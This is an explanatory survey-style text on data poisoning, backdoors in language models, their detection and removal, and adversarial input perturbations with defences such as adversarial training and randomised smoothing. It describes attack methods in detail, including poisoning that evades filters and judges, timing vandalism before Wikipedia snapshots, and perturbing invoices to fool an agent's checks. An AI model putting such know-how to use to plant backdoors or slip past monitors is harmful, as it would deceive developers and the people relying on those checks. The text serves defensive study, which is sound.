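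The estimate reflects domain prices in 2023, and some of the datasets have since become safer. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M, began to publish SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

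Uptake may be slow partly because hash checks reject a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in an older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Hosts had probably just resized or compressed most of the others. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of these images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original.

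Hashes also don't protect against material that is bad only at the moment of collection. Carlini and colleagues noticed that Wikipedia's official snapshots, which many developers use for training, copy articles in a predictable order. An attacker could vandalise an article minutes before it is copied, and the snapshot would preserve the edit even if a volunteer removed it soon afterwards. Ignoring rate limits and bans on abusive accounts, the researchers estimated that this could affect 6.5% of English articles. They also estimated that, of the bad edits editors catch, half are reverted within five minutes and 90% within a day. Holding each snapshot for a day and then applying trusted editors' corrections would therefore help.

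The open web has no equivalent of Wikipedia's editors and no trusted original to compare copies with. The Pravda network's articles were already propaganda when Common Crawl first copied them, so a developer with a perfect record of their origin and integrity would still have to decide whether to use them.

Data records also don't reveal a backdoor that an attacker plants by editing neurons in a finished checkpoint. Microsoft's Lazarus method, which Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, needs no retraining, so training data logs would contain no trace of the edit. A signed hash of the checkpoint would reveal an edit made after the developer signed, but not if the attacker was the signer.

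### Screening the data

Some of the tools developers use to screen data for quality also remove poison. Deduplication deletes exact and near copies, which weakens any attack that repeats one text. An attacker can get around it by having a language model reword the text several hundred times. Outlier detection converts each record into a list of numbers, so that similar records lie close together, and flags the ones that stand apart. One such method, Spectral Signatures, finds the direction in which the records vary most and removes those furthest out along it. A developer can also have a language model judge whether each record looks suspicious.

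These methods work well against crude poisoning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge on a dataset in which the unusual word "BadMagick" served as a trigger. Each method caught every poisoned record. The researchers then built an attack that evaded both.

They started from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers used for fine-tuning. A "teacher" model wrote new answers, with a hidden instruction to love a certain target and an open instruction to be brief. The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. They then deleted every record that matched any of about 100 patterns linked to the target, such as "Parliament" or "sterling" for the United Kingdom. A language-model judge read each remaining record three times, and they deleted any in which it detected the slightest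 favour towards the target.

The remaining records looked like training data for a model that gives short answers. One record pairs a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit with the answer "59°". "Student" models fine-tuned on these records still picked up the teacher's affection for the target. The researchers measured this by counting how often the students named the target in response to 50 versions of the request "Name your favourite ...". Students trained on clean short answers almost never named it.

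The attack builds on subliminal learning, in which a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, such as a liking for owls from strings of numbers. That effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different families. Phantom Transfer worked across families, for example from Google's Gemma-3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn many of the same associations between style and subject in pretraining, so a faint tone in the answers can point different models to the same target. They have not identified which features of the text carry the signal.

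The researchers tested eleven defences on the data, counting a control that removed 10% of the records at random. Word-frequency filters and language-model judges each came in a basic and an "oracle" version. The oracle judge received a full description of the attack, including the target, and the oracle word filter had a clean version of the same dataset for comparison. Another defence used a model to rewrite every answer. Four more were outlier detectors, and the last was a classifier trained on actual poisoned records for all four targets.

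No word filter or judge flagged more than 6% of the poisoned records, about the rate at which the basic versions flagged clean ones. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each of two student models named the target after three of the treatments, with Gemma-3 as the teacher.

| Target | GPT-4.1: random removal | GPT-4.1: oracle judge | GPT-4.1: rewriting | GPT-4.1 Mini: random removal | GPT-4.1 Mini: oracle judge | GPT-4.1 Mini: rewriting |
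|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 | 66 | 46 | 32 |
| Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 | 78 | 68 | 24 |
| Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 | 59 | 55 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 | 36 | 32 | 52 |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates how well rewriting worked. In GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the effect by more than half for three of the four targets, though the score for the United Kingdom rose. The classifier cut the Stalin score to zero in the same model but left the others between 34% and 56%. Each score comes from only 50 questions, so small differences mean little. Still, a defender who knew the target and the method in advance could not reliably stop the attack, and a real defender would know neither.

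The attack requires a lot of control over the dataset, however. In the main experiments, the attacker had written every answer in it. When the researchers mixed in clean records, success depended on the proportion of poisoned records, not their number, so mixing data from several independent suppliers should weaken this attack. Souly and colleagues found the reverse for their backdoors, where success depended on the number of poisoned records. The researchers did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything the judges missed.

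In another version, half the records were clean, and the other half paired instructions rewritten in a faintly pro-Reagan tone with faintly pro-Catholic answers. Models trained on this mixture favoured Catholicism more when the question mentioned Reagan. The oracle judge and rewriting also failed to remove this backdoor.

Asking the finished model about its likes revealed the simpler attack. A second model read the answers and judged that "something is off" in every test of the poisoned model, but also in 30% of tests of the clean one. The questions worked much less well on the backdoored version because they did not mention Reagan.

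These results make provenance more valuable to a firm that buys fine-tuning data. Reading the answers reveals almost nothing about the hidden instruction that shaped them, so the firm needs to know which model generated them and under what instructions. The supplier can still omit the crucial instruction from the provenance record, and a signature would only confirm that the supplier wrote the record.

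### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A developer can also train so that a small amount of poisoned data cannot change the result, whatever that data contains. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed splitting the training data into parts that share no records, training a separate model on each part, and choosing each answer by a vote among the models.

Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning answer and n₂ the number for the runner-up. Each poisoned record lands in one part and so influences one model. An attacker with r poisoned records can therefore change at most r votes. The most damaging change takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The winner is certain to stay ahead as long as:

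n₁ − r > n₂ + r, or r < (n₁ − n₂) ÷ 2

Suppose 50 small models, each trained on a separate part of the data, sort an invoice into one of three classes. Of these, 34 vote "genuine", 9 vote "fraudulent" and 7 vote "duplicate". "Genuine" leads by 25 votes, and each poisoned record can at worst move one vote from "genuine" to "fraudulent", which narrows the lead by two. Twelve poisoned records could reduce the result to 22 votes against 21, and "genuine" would still win, but a thirteenth could make it 21 against 22. Several poisoned records in the same part would have less effect, because together they could change only one vote.

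The guarantee depends on how the developer assigns records to parts. If the developer assigns them in rotation, inserting one record shifts every later record to the next part and can affect every model. Using a hash of each record's content to choose its part avoids this. Altering a record then counts as two changes, because it may remove the old version from one part and add the new version to another.

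Applying the method to language models would take a great deal of compute. To tolerate 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need a gap of at least 501 votes, and so at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. The largest training run by Souly and colleagues used 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. Dividing those tokens among 501 models would leave about 519 million each, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough for only 26 million parameters. Hundreds of models that small would not match one good model, and the host would have to run all of them for every request.

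Voting is also hard to apply to text, because two good answers to the same question rarely use the same words. The models would have to vote on each token in turn, and the guarantee for a whole answer would be no stronger than the guarantee for the closest vote. Fine-tuning many copies of one existing model on separate parts of the data would take less compute than training each model from scratch, but a backdoor already in that model would control all the votes. Voting suits small classifiers better, such as the monitor that approves or blocks an agent's commands.

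### Searching the finished model for a backdoor

Most companies never see the training data of the models they use, so they can only test the finished model. One way is to search for a backdoor's trigger, as Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner does. It has the model generate text without a prompt, which may reproduce fragments of the poisoned data it memorised, and uses these to reconstruct the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, among models with up to 14 billion parameters, the scanner detected 36 of 41 (88%) with a backdoor that produces a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made the model write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

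Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would have about an even chance of passing all 13 without a mistake. That error rate would be a serious problem when scanning thousands of models. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names indicate that their tendency to refuse requests has been removed. At that rate, if ten of these models had backdoors, the scanner would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about 450 clean ones.

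The scanner also depends on the model revealing the poison in the text it generates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor was triggered by obsessive writing about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. A trigger defined by tone or subject has no fixed string for the scanner to recover.

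A tester who can only send requests has less information. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each of a model's outputs back in as its next input to see whether it would hit its own trigger by chance. Across six models, this happened in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the testers kept repeating the same prompt. Clean models gave false alarms in 2 of 1,185 rounds, or 0.17%. If rounds were independent, 100 of them would find a backdoor about 89% of the time and wrongly flag a clean model about 16% of the time. They are not really independent, since each starts from the last, and both false alarms came from the same model. Even so, a tiny error rate per round can add up over a long test.

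Testers with access to a model's parameters can look for signs of a backdoor in how fine-tuning changed them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that flagged every backdoored model in the study, but at first also flagged 2 of 6 clean models. The training program had used smaller steps for those two than for the clean models used to set the threshold. After the researchers rescaled the parameter changes to a common size, the test flagged none of the 6 and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. The initial false alarms suggest that a false alarm rate measured on models trained one way may not hold for models trained another way.

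Activation analysis examines the signals inside a model while it processes a request. A probe, a simple classifier trained on these signals, can do very well in controlled conditions. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that scored above 99%, where guessing scores 50%, at separating imminent misbehaviour from normal behaviour in deliberately backdoored models. This score does not translate directly into a false alarm rate, which depends on where the tester sets the threshold.

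Detecting a backdoor trigger from a model's internal signals is easier than using those signals to switch off the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that change language when a trigger appears and found internal features that indicated the trigger almost perfectly. Some of these features had no control over the behaviour, but suppressing certain others prevented it. Harabor and colleagues tried to turn off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing their internal signals along a direction taken from a probe, which worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a defender would need to know the trigger first.

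All these tests rely on a model behaving the same way in service as it does in the laboratory. Eisenbarth (2026), in *FloatDoor*, reports a backdoor that needs no trigger in the input. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and the attack amplifies these differences so that the model misbehaves only on the platform the attacker chose. The parameters are identical on every platform, so their hashes match. An auditor would have to test the model on the same hardware and software that the host will use.

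### Removing a backdoor

Further training on clean data does not always remove a backdoor. The command backdoor in the work of Hu and colleagues survived three clean training stages. Backdoors in models that take both images and text show similar resistance. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), clean fine-tuning left the attack success rate above 83% for five of six attacks on one model. On another model, fine-tuning nearly eliminated one attack, but the model's score on ordinary questions fell from 83.6 to 8.7.

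Newer methods target the backdoor more precisely. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from November 2026, describes three and reports that in some tests they cut attack success from nearly 100% to between 0 and 10%. One works on adapters, the small sets of extra parameters that many developers train instead of changing the whole model. It finds the directions in the adapter's parameters through which the backdoor acts and removes them without retraining. The same general idea reduced attack success to 0% in every setting in the vision-language study.

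Another of the three methods works during training. The developer adds several specialised blocks to the model, steers the malicious behaviour into one of them, and switches that block off before release. This suits a developer who suspects the data is poisoned but has to use it anyway.

The remaining method is for a defender who doesn't know the trigger and has no clean copy of the model. The defender makes several copies, plants a different known backdoor in each, and looks for internal components that all the backdoors use. Suppressing these components disables the unknown backdoor as well, and a little ordinary training repairs the side effects.

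Several other studies also found that different backdoors in a model share mechanisms. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore it, which can also weaken a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training a model to drop one backdoor can remove others. According to *BackFlush* (2026), a model that already has a backdoor learns a new one more easily, which offers a way to detect the existing one. The paper's removal method reduced the attack success rate from 95–99% to under 1%.

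The approach does not always transfer to other kinds of model. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested it on a retriever, a model that picks the documents an agent will read. With the trigger present, the agent's score for answer quality on one test fell from about 54 to 26 out of 100. Fine-tuning on clean data made almost no difference, and planting a second backdoor and then removing it left the original in place.

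A defender also has to know when to use these tools. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) applied direction removal to adapters and found that the method could not distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary skill. It damaged a clean adapter trained to give short replies. The paper recommends testing models' behaviour first and cleaning only the suspicious ones, but false alarms and missed triggers then become a problem again. Removal is easier if an attack has already exposed the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method for that case, in which the defender can compare the model's responses with and without the trigger.

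### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Every detection rate above was measured on backdoors that researchers planted by known methods. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a better test cannot always detect a backdoor.

One of their constructions uses a digital signature, the same tool that protects a list of hashes. The attacker builds a signature check into the model. If an input contains a valid signature, hidden in details too small to notice, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. Seeing some triggered inputs would not help the tester make new ones. The construction works for any model, but someone who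 can read the model's parameters might notice the signature check.

The other construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of model, which computes many random features of its input and trains only the final step that combines them. The attacker uses clean data and follows the training procedure correctly, except for replacing its random numbers with ones that look random but contain a secret pattern. To find the pattern, a tester would have to solve continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

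The proofs assume that the tester has limited computing power and that the cryptographic problems are hard to solve. They also assume an attacker who runs the training, such as a company that trains models for others, rather than someone who only posts poisoned comments on websites. The stronger construction covers certain simple models, and the paper does not extend it to today's large language models. So the theorem is compatible with a scanner that catches 36 of 41 ordinary backdoors, but it rules out a general test that could certify any model from any supplier as clean.

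A customer wanting more assurance could ask the supplier to repeat the training with random numbers that the customer chose, and compare the hash of the result. That would require a complete record of the data and code, training that gives exactly the same result each time and, for a large model, an enormous amount of computing. A matching hash would show only that the supplier followed the recorded procedure on the recorded data. The false medical claims in the experiment by Alber and colleagues could have had an accurate source record, a matching hash and a valid signature. A hospital would have to check such claims against medical evidence, and test what the model does with them to learn whether it is safe to use.

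## Adversarial input perturbation and adversarial training

A model trained on clean data can still make mistakes when an attacker makes a small, calculated change to its input. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that one of the simplest kinds of model has this weakness, which researchers had earlier attributed to the extreme complexity of neural networks.

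### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. For input values x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the score is:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. Suppose an attacker wants to lower the score and may change each value by at most ε. (In this section, ε is the size of a change to an input, not a measure of privacy.) The attacker subtracts ε from every value with a positive weight and adds ε to every value with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by ε times the size of that weight, so the total shift is:

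ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Each value has 256 levels, from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A common limit for attacks is 8 levels, so ε = 8/255. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01, the largest possible shift is:

(8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

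Changing each colour value by no more than about 3% of its range could move a score from 0.5 to −0.46. With the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, the right class's probability would drop from 62% to 39%.

Random changes of the same size do far less, because most of them cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.01 and the attacker chose each sign by coin toss, the typical shift would be about 0.017, or 55 times smaller. A model can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail on a calculated change. The largest shift grows with the number of values, as long as the weights stay about the same size. An attacker can change many values in a speech recording, which often has 16,000 samples per second.

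Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They allowed each pixel to change by up to a quarter of its range, which is easy to notice, but people could still read the digits.

### From a linear score to a neural network

A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, so the attacker works from the gradient instead. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and uses the gradient with respect to the input to raise it. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

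x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the parameters and L the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every pixel value moves by the full ε. One network for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the test images when they were altered this way.

A single step works best if the gradient stays the same all the way, which it often doesn't. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a series of smaller steps, known as projected gradient descent:

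xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

After each step of size α, the projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge, and the attacker recalculates the gradient. Suppose a colour value is originally 100, it may change by at most 8 levels, and each step is 2 levels. The attack starts at a random point in the range, say 103. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. If changes elsewhere in the image reverse the gradient, the value goes back down.

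Ordinary training offers almost no protection against adversarial perturbations. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a network that correctly classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images but 0% under attack with a limit of 8 levels.

It is less certain how well the linear argument explains deep networks. A common type of network divides the space of possible images into regions and behaves linearly within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version usually lay in different regions, and that the path between them crossed from one region to another more often than a path in a random direction. The linear argument still shows how many small changes can add up, but a deep network does not behave as a single linear classifier.

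Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation instead. They collected images that a network assigned to a class with over 90% confidence and estimated how many independent directions the images varied in. Real photographs of a class varied in only 10 to 20 directions, depending on the measure. The images classified as cats varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, and many looked like noise. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small change to a photograph of a dog can move it into the cat region.

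Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, though even the best were far from the human range. This correlation doesn't show that reducing the dimensions would make a network robust.

### Attacking from a copy

Companies that rent out models usually keep the parameters secret, but an attacker can often do without them. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model for the same task, computes a perturbation on it, and sends the altered input to the real target. This can work because models trained on similar data tend to learn similar patterns.

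Mądry and colleagues measured transfer on a network they had trained to resist attacks. It classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 50.0% when a seven-step attack used its own gradients. Accuracy was 64.2% when the attack came from a separately trained copy. Perturbations from a copy with only ordinary training left accuracy at 86.0%, so the attack's success depended heavily on the choice of substitute.

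Query limits slow an attacker who searches by trial and error, but a transfer attack may need only one request to the target.

### When the policy check is another neural network

Suppose the firm's accounts assistant reads scanned invoices, and a dishonest supplier is already on the list of approved payees. The supplier sends an invoice for $1,900 with a perturbation that makes the assistant read $7,900. The invoice looks ordinary, so it passes the content filter. The action check allows the proposed payment because it goes to an approved account, falls within the usual limit and matches the employee's request. Comparing the payment with the firm's purchase order would stop it, because the amount on the order does not come from the image.

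The firm might instead have a second neural network read the invoice and compare the two results. This would catch an attack aimed only at the first network. But an attacker who has copies of both can look for a perturbation δ that raises the sum of their losses:

L₁(x + δ) + L₂(x + δ)

The gradient of this sum is the sum of the two gradients, so the same step-by-step method applies. Finding one change that works on both networks may be harder, particularly if they are very different. If they share the component that processes images, attacking one network may be enough to fool both. Either way, the firm can't estimate an attacker's success rate by multiplying the networks' ordinary error rates. If each network misreads 1% of normal invoices, a deliberate attacker may still succeed more often than once in 10,000 attempts.

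Attackers can also use images to attack models that process both images and text. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes along with the words. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, explain that most adversarial attacks on these models target the encoder and that the errors spread through the rest of the system. The attacker may need access only to the encoder, which is a serious weakness if a product uses a published one.

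The survey covers attacks that make a model write text the attacker chose and attacks that make an agent leak its user's conversation. A rule on outgoing messages could still block the leak, but it would not stop another attack in the survey, which delays the signal that ends an answer. The model then writes at great length and uses up the host's computing power without producing anything forbidden.

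Most of this research concerns images. Li and colleagues expect the main ideas to carry over to audio, video and other sensors, though the details will differ. Microphones and rooms distort sound, for example, so a perturbation that works in a digital file may fail when someone plays it through a loudspeaker.

Text differs more because an attacker can't change a word, unlike a pixel value, by a small amount such as 8/255. The attacker has to replace, insert or delete whole tokens, which may make the text look strange or change its meaning. Gradients can still help to choose the changes. Researchers usually limit how many tokens may change rather than the size of each change.

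Giving a model more time to reason before it answers might help if something else in the request, such as an email stating the correct amount, contradicts the altered input. If the image is the only evidence, the model reasons from whatever the encoder produced, and more reasoning could just make the wrong answer more elaborate.

### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training deals with the weakness in the model itself. Mądry and colleagues describe it as a contest between two calculations:

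min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches for the permitted perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the parameters θ to make that worst-case loss as small as possible, on average over the training images (E stands for the average). With a limit of 8 levels and ten attack steps, one training step goes as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of images with their correct labels and adds a random change of up to 8 levels to each colour value.
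2. It runs the images through the network and calculates how the loss depends on each value.
3. It moves every value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, then brings any value outside the limit back to the edge.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it has made ten moves.
5. It runs the altered images through the network again, with their original labels, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss.

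On the next batch, the attack targets the updated network. A photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog" throughout, so the network gradually learns to give the same answer across the permitted changes.

Danskin's theorem gives some mathematical support for training on the altered images alone. It shows that, for sufficiently smooth functions, adjusting the parameters to lower the loss at the worst perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't fully meet the theorem's conditions, and the attack finds only an approximate worst case, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss still fell steadily in practice.

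The success of adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack used in training and the size of the network. Networks trained with large one-step perturbations learned to handle those but had no resistance to the multi-step attack. Size matters because separating the classes with a margin around every image takes a more complicated boundary. Some small networks trained against the stronger attack put every image in the same class.

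### What robustness costs

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models listed on the leaderboard in July 2026 with ordinary models. The table gives the most robust model for each test, with accuracies in per cent.

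| Images | Limit on the change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels per value | 93.6 | 75.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Total length 0.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels per value | 75.1 | 44.8 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet | 4 levels per value | 78.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small images, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs. "Total length" is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with values scaled from 0 to 1. The first row shows progress since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues' network reached 45.8% under a 20-step attack with the same limit. But the newest model on the leaderboard is from 2024, so the table may not include the best current methods.

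The last column overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often have different designs from the robust ones. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the 8-level limit and 8.5 on ImageNet. For more than half of those CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. A loss of 7.6 points means about 760 extra mistakes on 10,000 ordinary photographs, whether or not anyone is attacking.

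Adversarial training often reduces accuracy on normal inputs, but not always. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it cut a network's error rate on normal handwritten digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. That was an easier task, on which the network was already nearly perfect.

Adversarial training also requires a lot of computing. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that using a ten-step attack multiplies the computing needed for each round of training by about nine. They used hundreds of millions of computer-generated images to train a CIFAR-10 model to a robust accuracy of 73.7%, a record at the time. From many smaller training runs, they predicted that more computing and data would raise robust accuracy only slowly, to a plateau near 90%.

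To find out why, the researchers looked at the 2,629 altered images that still fooled their best model. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify them, and the team concluded that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some of these had been changed into a recognisable picture of something else. If people correctly classified every image that the model did, they would score about 90% on the whole test.

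Three colleagues are a small, unrepresentative sample, but their results suggest that part of the remaining error comes from the test. A model shouldn't get credit for answering "horse" when the attack has produced a convincing picture of a different animal. Even so, matching the human figure with the same training method would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. A better method could require less computation.

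### Changes that the training did not cover

Adversarial training protects only against the kinds of change that the inner attack searches for. A network trained on changes of up to 8 levels per value has not been trained to handle a rotated picture or a sticker that replaces a few dozen pixels. Larger changes of the same kind can also cause errors. Mądry and colleagues trained a handwriting model to resist changes of up to 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply just above that limit.

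The limits also measure different things, either the change to each value or the total length of the change. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels, the limit per value, gives a total length of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. Changing a single value by 128 levels gives a total length of about 0.5, but that change is 16 times the limit per value. Training on many small changes therefore doesn't guarantee protection against one large change, even if its total length is smaller.

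*Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, attacks each model under separate limits on the largest change to any single input value, the Euclidean length of the overall change, and the sum of the absolute changes. This can reveal weaknesses that testing under only one kind of limit would miss. Developers can also train against several kinds at once, which takes more computation, but they must still decide in advance which ones to include.

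In *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of AI governance, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) find that defences tuned to fixed attacks often work less well when attackers adapt or switch to another type of input. This applies to defences for images, text and combinations of the two. Lighter defences, such as input filters, are easier to deploy than adversarial training but cover fewer attacks.

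### Why weak defences looked strong

If an attack fails, a perturbation that would have worked may still exist. Salvatore and colleagues therefore treat measured robust accuracy as an upper limit on the true figure, since a better attack could lower the measurement. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks broke most of the defences proposed without a proof of robustness. They cite a paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images.

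Many of these defences interfered with the attacker's calculation without removing the underlying weakness. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network classifies the image. Changing a value by one level usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a standard attack fails. A change of 8 levels can still move many values to the next multiple. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, or compute the perturbation on a network without rounding, and then test the result on the full system. Researchers call an attack designed around a particular defence an adaptive attack.

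Even without such a trick, testing with too few attack steps can make a network look more robust than it is. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 56.1% of images correctly under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier reported that training on one-step attacks cut a network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. They tested the network with the same one-step method they used in training, so the improvement probably overstates how well it would have resisted a determined attacker.

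A sound evaluation starts by stating what the attacker may change, by how much, and what they know. Testers should then assume the attacker knows how the defence works, and attack the complete system, including any filters. They should give the attack more steps and random starting points until it stops improving. AutoAttack is useful for comparing models, but its attacks are fixed, so a new defence also needs to be tested with attacks designed specifically to break it.

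Simple checks can expose a faulty test. An attacker with the parameters should do at least as well as one without them, so *Auto-ART* checks for large differences between the two kinds of attack before it runs the full evaluation. A larger permitted change should never make the attack less successful. Mądry and colleagues criticise a paper that reported 70% accuracy with changes of up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel value by just over 0.5 can turn every image the same shade of grey, and no classifier could tell them apart.

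Jiang and colleagues recommend testing high-risk systems before deployment with adaptive attacks, both with and without access to the model's internals. A firm that rents a model can attack it only by sending requests, so it must rely on the developer for tests that need internal access. The firm should ask which attacks the developer tried and whether the tests included the filters the firm will use.

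### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing is a way to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change a model's answer. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ, sets how strong the noise is.

Let p be the probability that the model gives the winning answer to a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with two classes, the answer stays the same for any change whose total length is less than:

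R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced the observed p. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by a distance ‖δ‖, the total length of the change. This does most damage if the boundary between the classes is flat and the shift heads straight for it. In that case, the winning probability falls from p to:

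Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

The answer keeps its majority as long as this probability is more than one half, which holds when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the proof does not depend on the network's design or parameters.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.3 could reduce the winning probability to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.64 could reduce it to 50%. An attacker could produce a perturbation of length 0.64 by changing a single colour value by 163 levels, or by changing each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by slightly under 3 levels. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the standard attack of 8 levels per value, which can have a length of 1.74.

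A 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 150,528 colour values, so the same radius allows an average change of only about 0.4 levels. Ordinary image files can't store a fraction of a level, but an attacker could instead change about 26,700 of the values by one level each.

The guarantee is still useful even though the system receives the image after any attack has taken place. If the answer for the received image has a radius of 0.64 and the original lies within that distance, the original would have produced the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because a model can misclassify the original and all its noisy copies in the same way.

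The system also can't calculate p exactly, so it estimates a safe lower limit from a sample. Proving a large radius takes many copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph on the hardware of the time. Getting an answer without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system declined to answer for 12% of the images because the vote was too close. An attacker could make the system decline more often by causing close votes.

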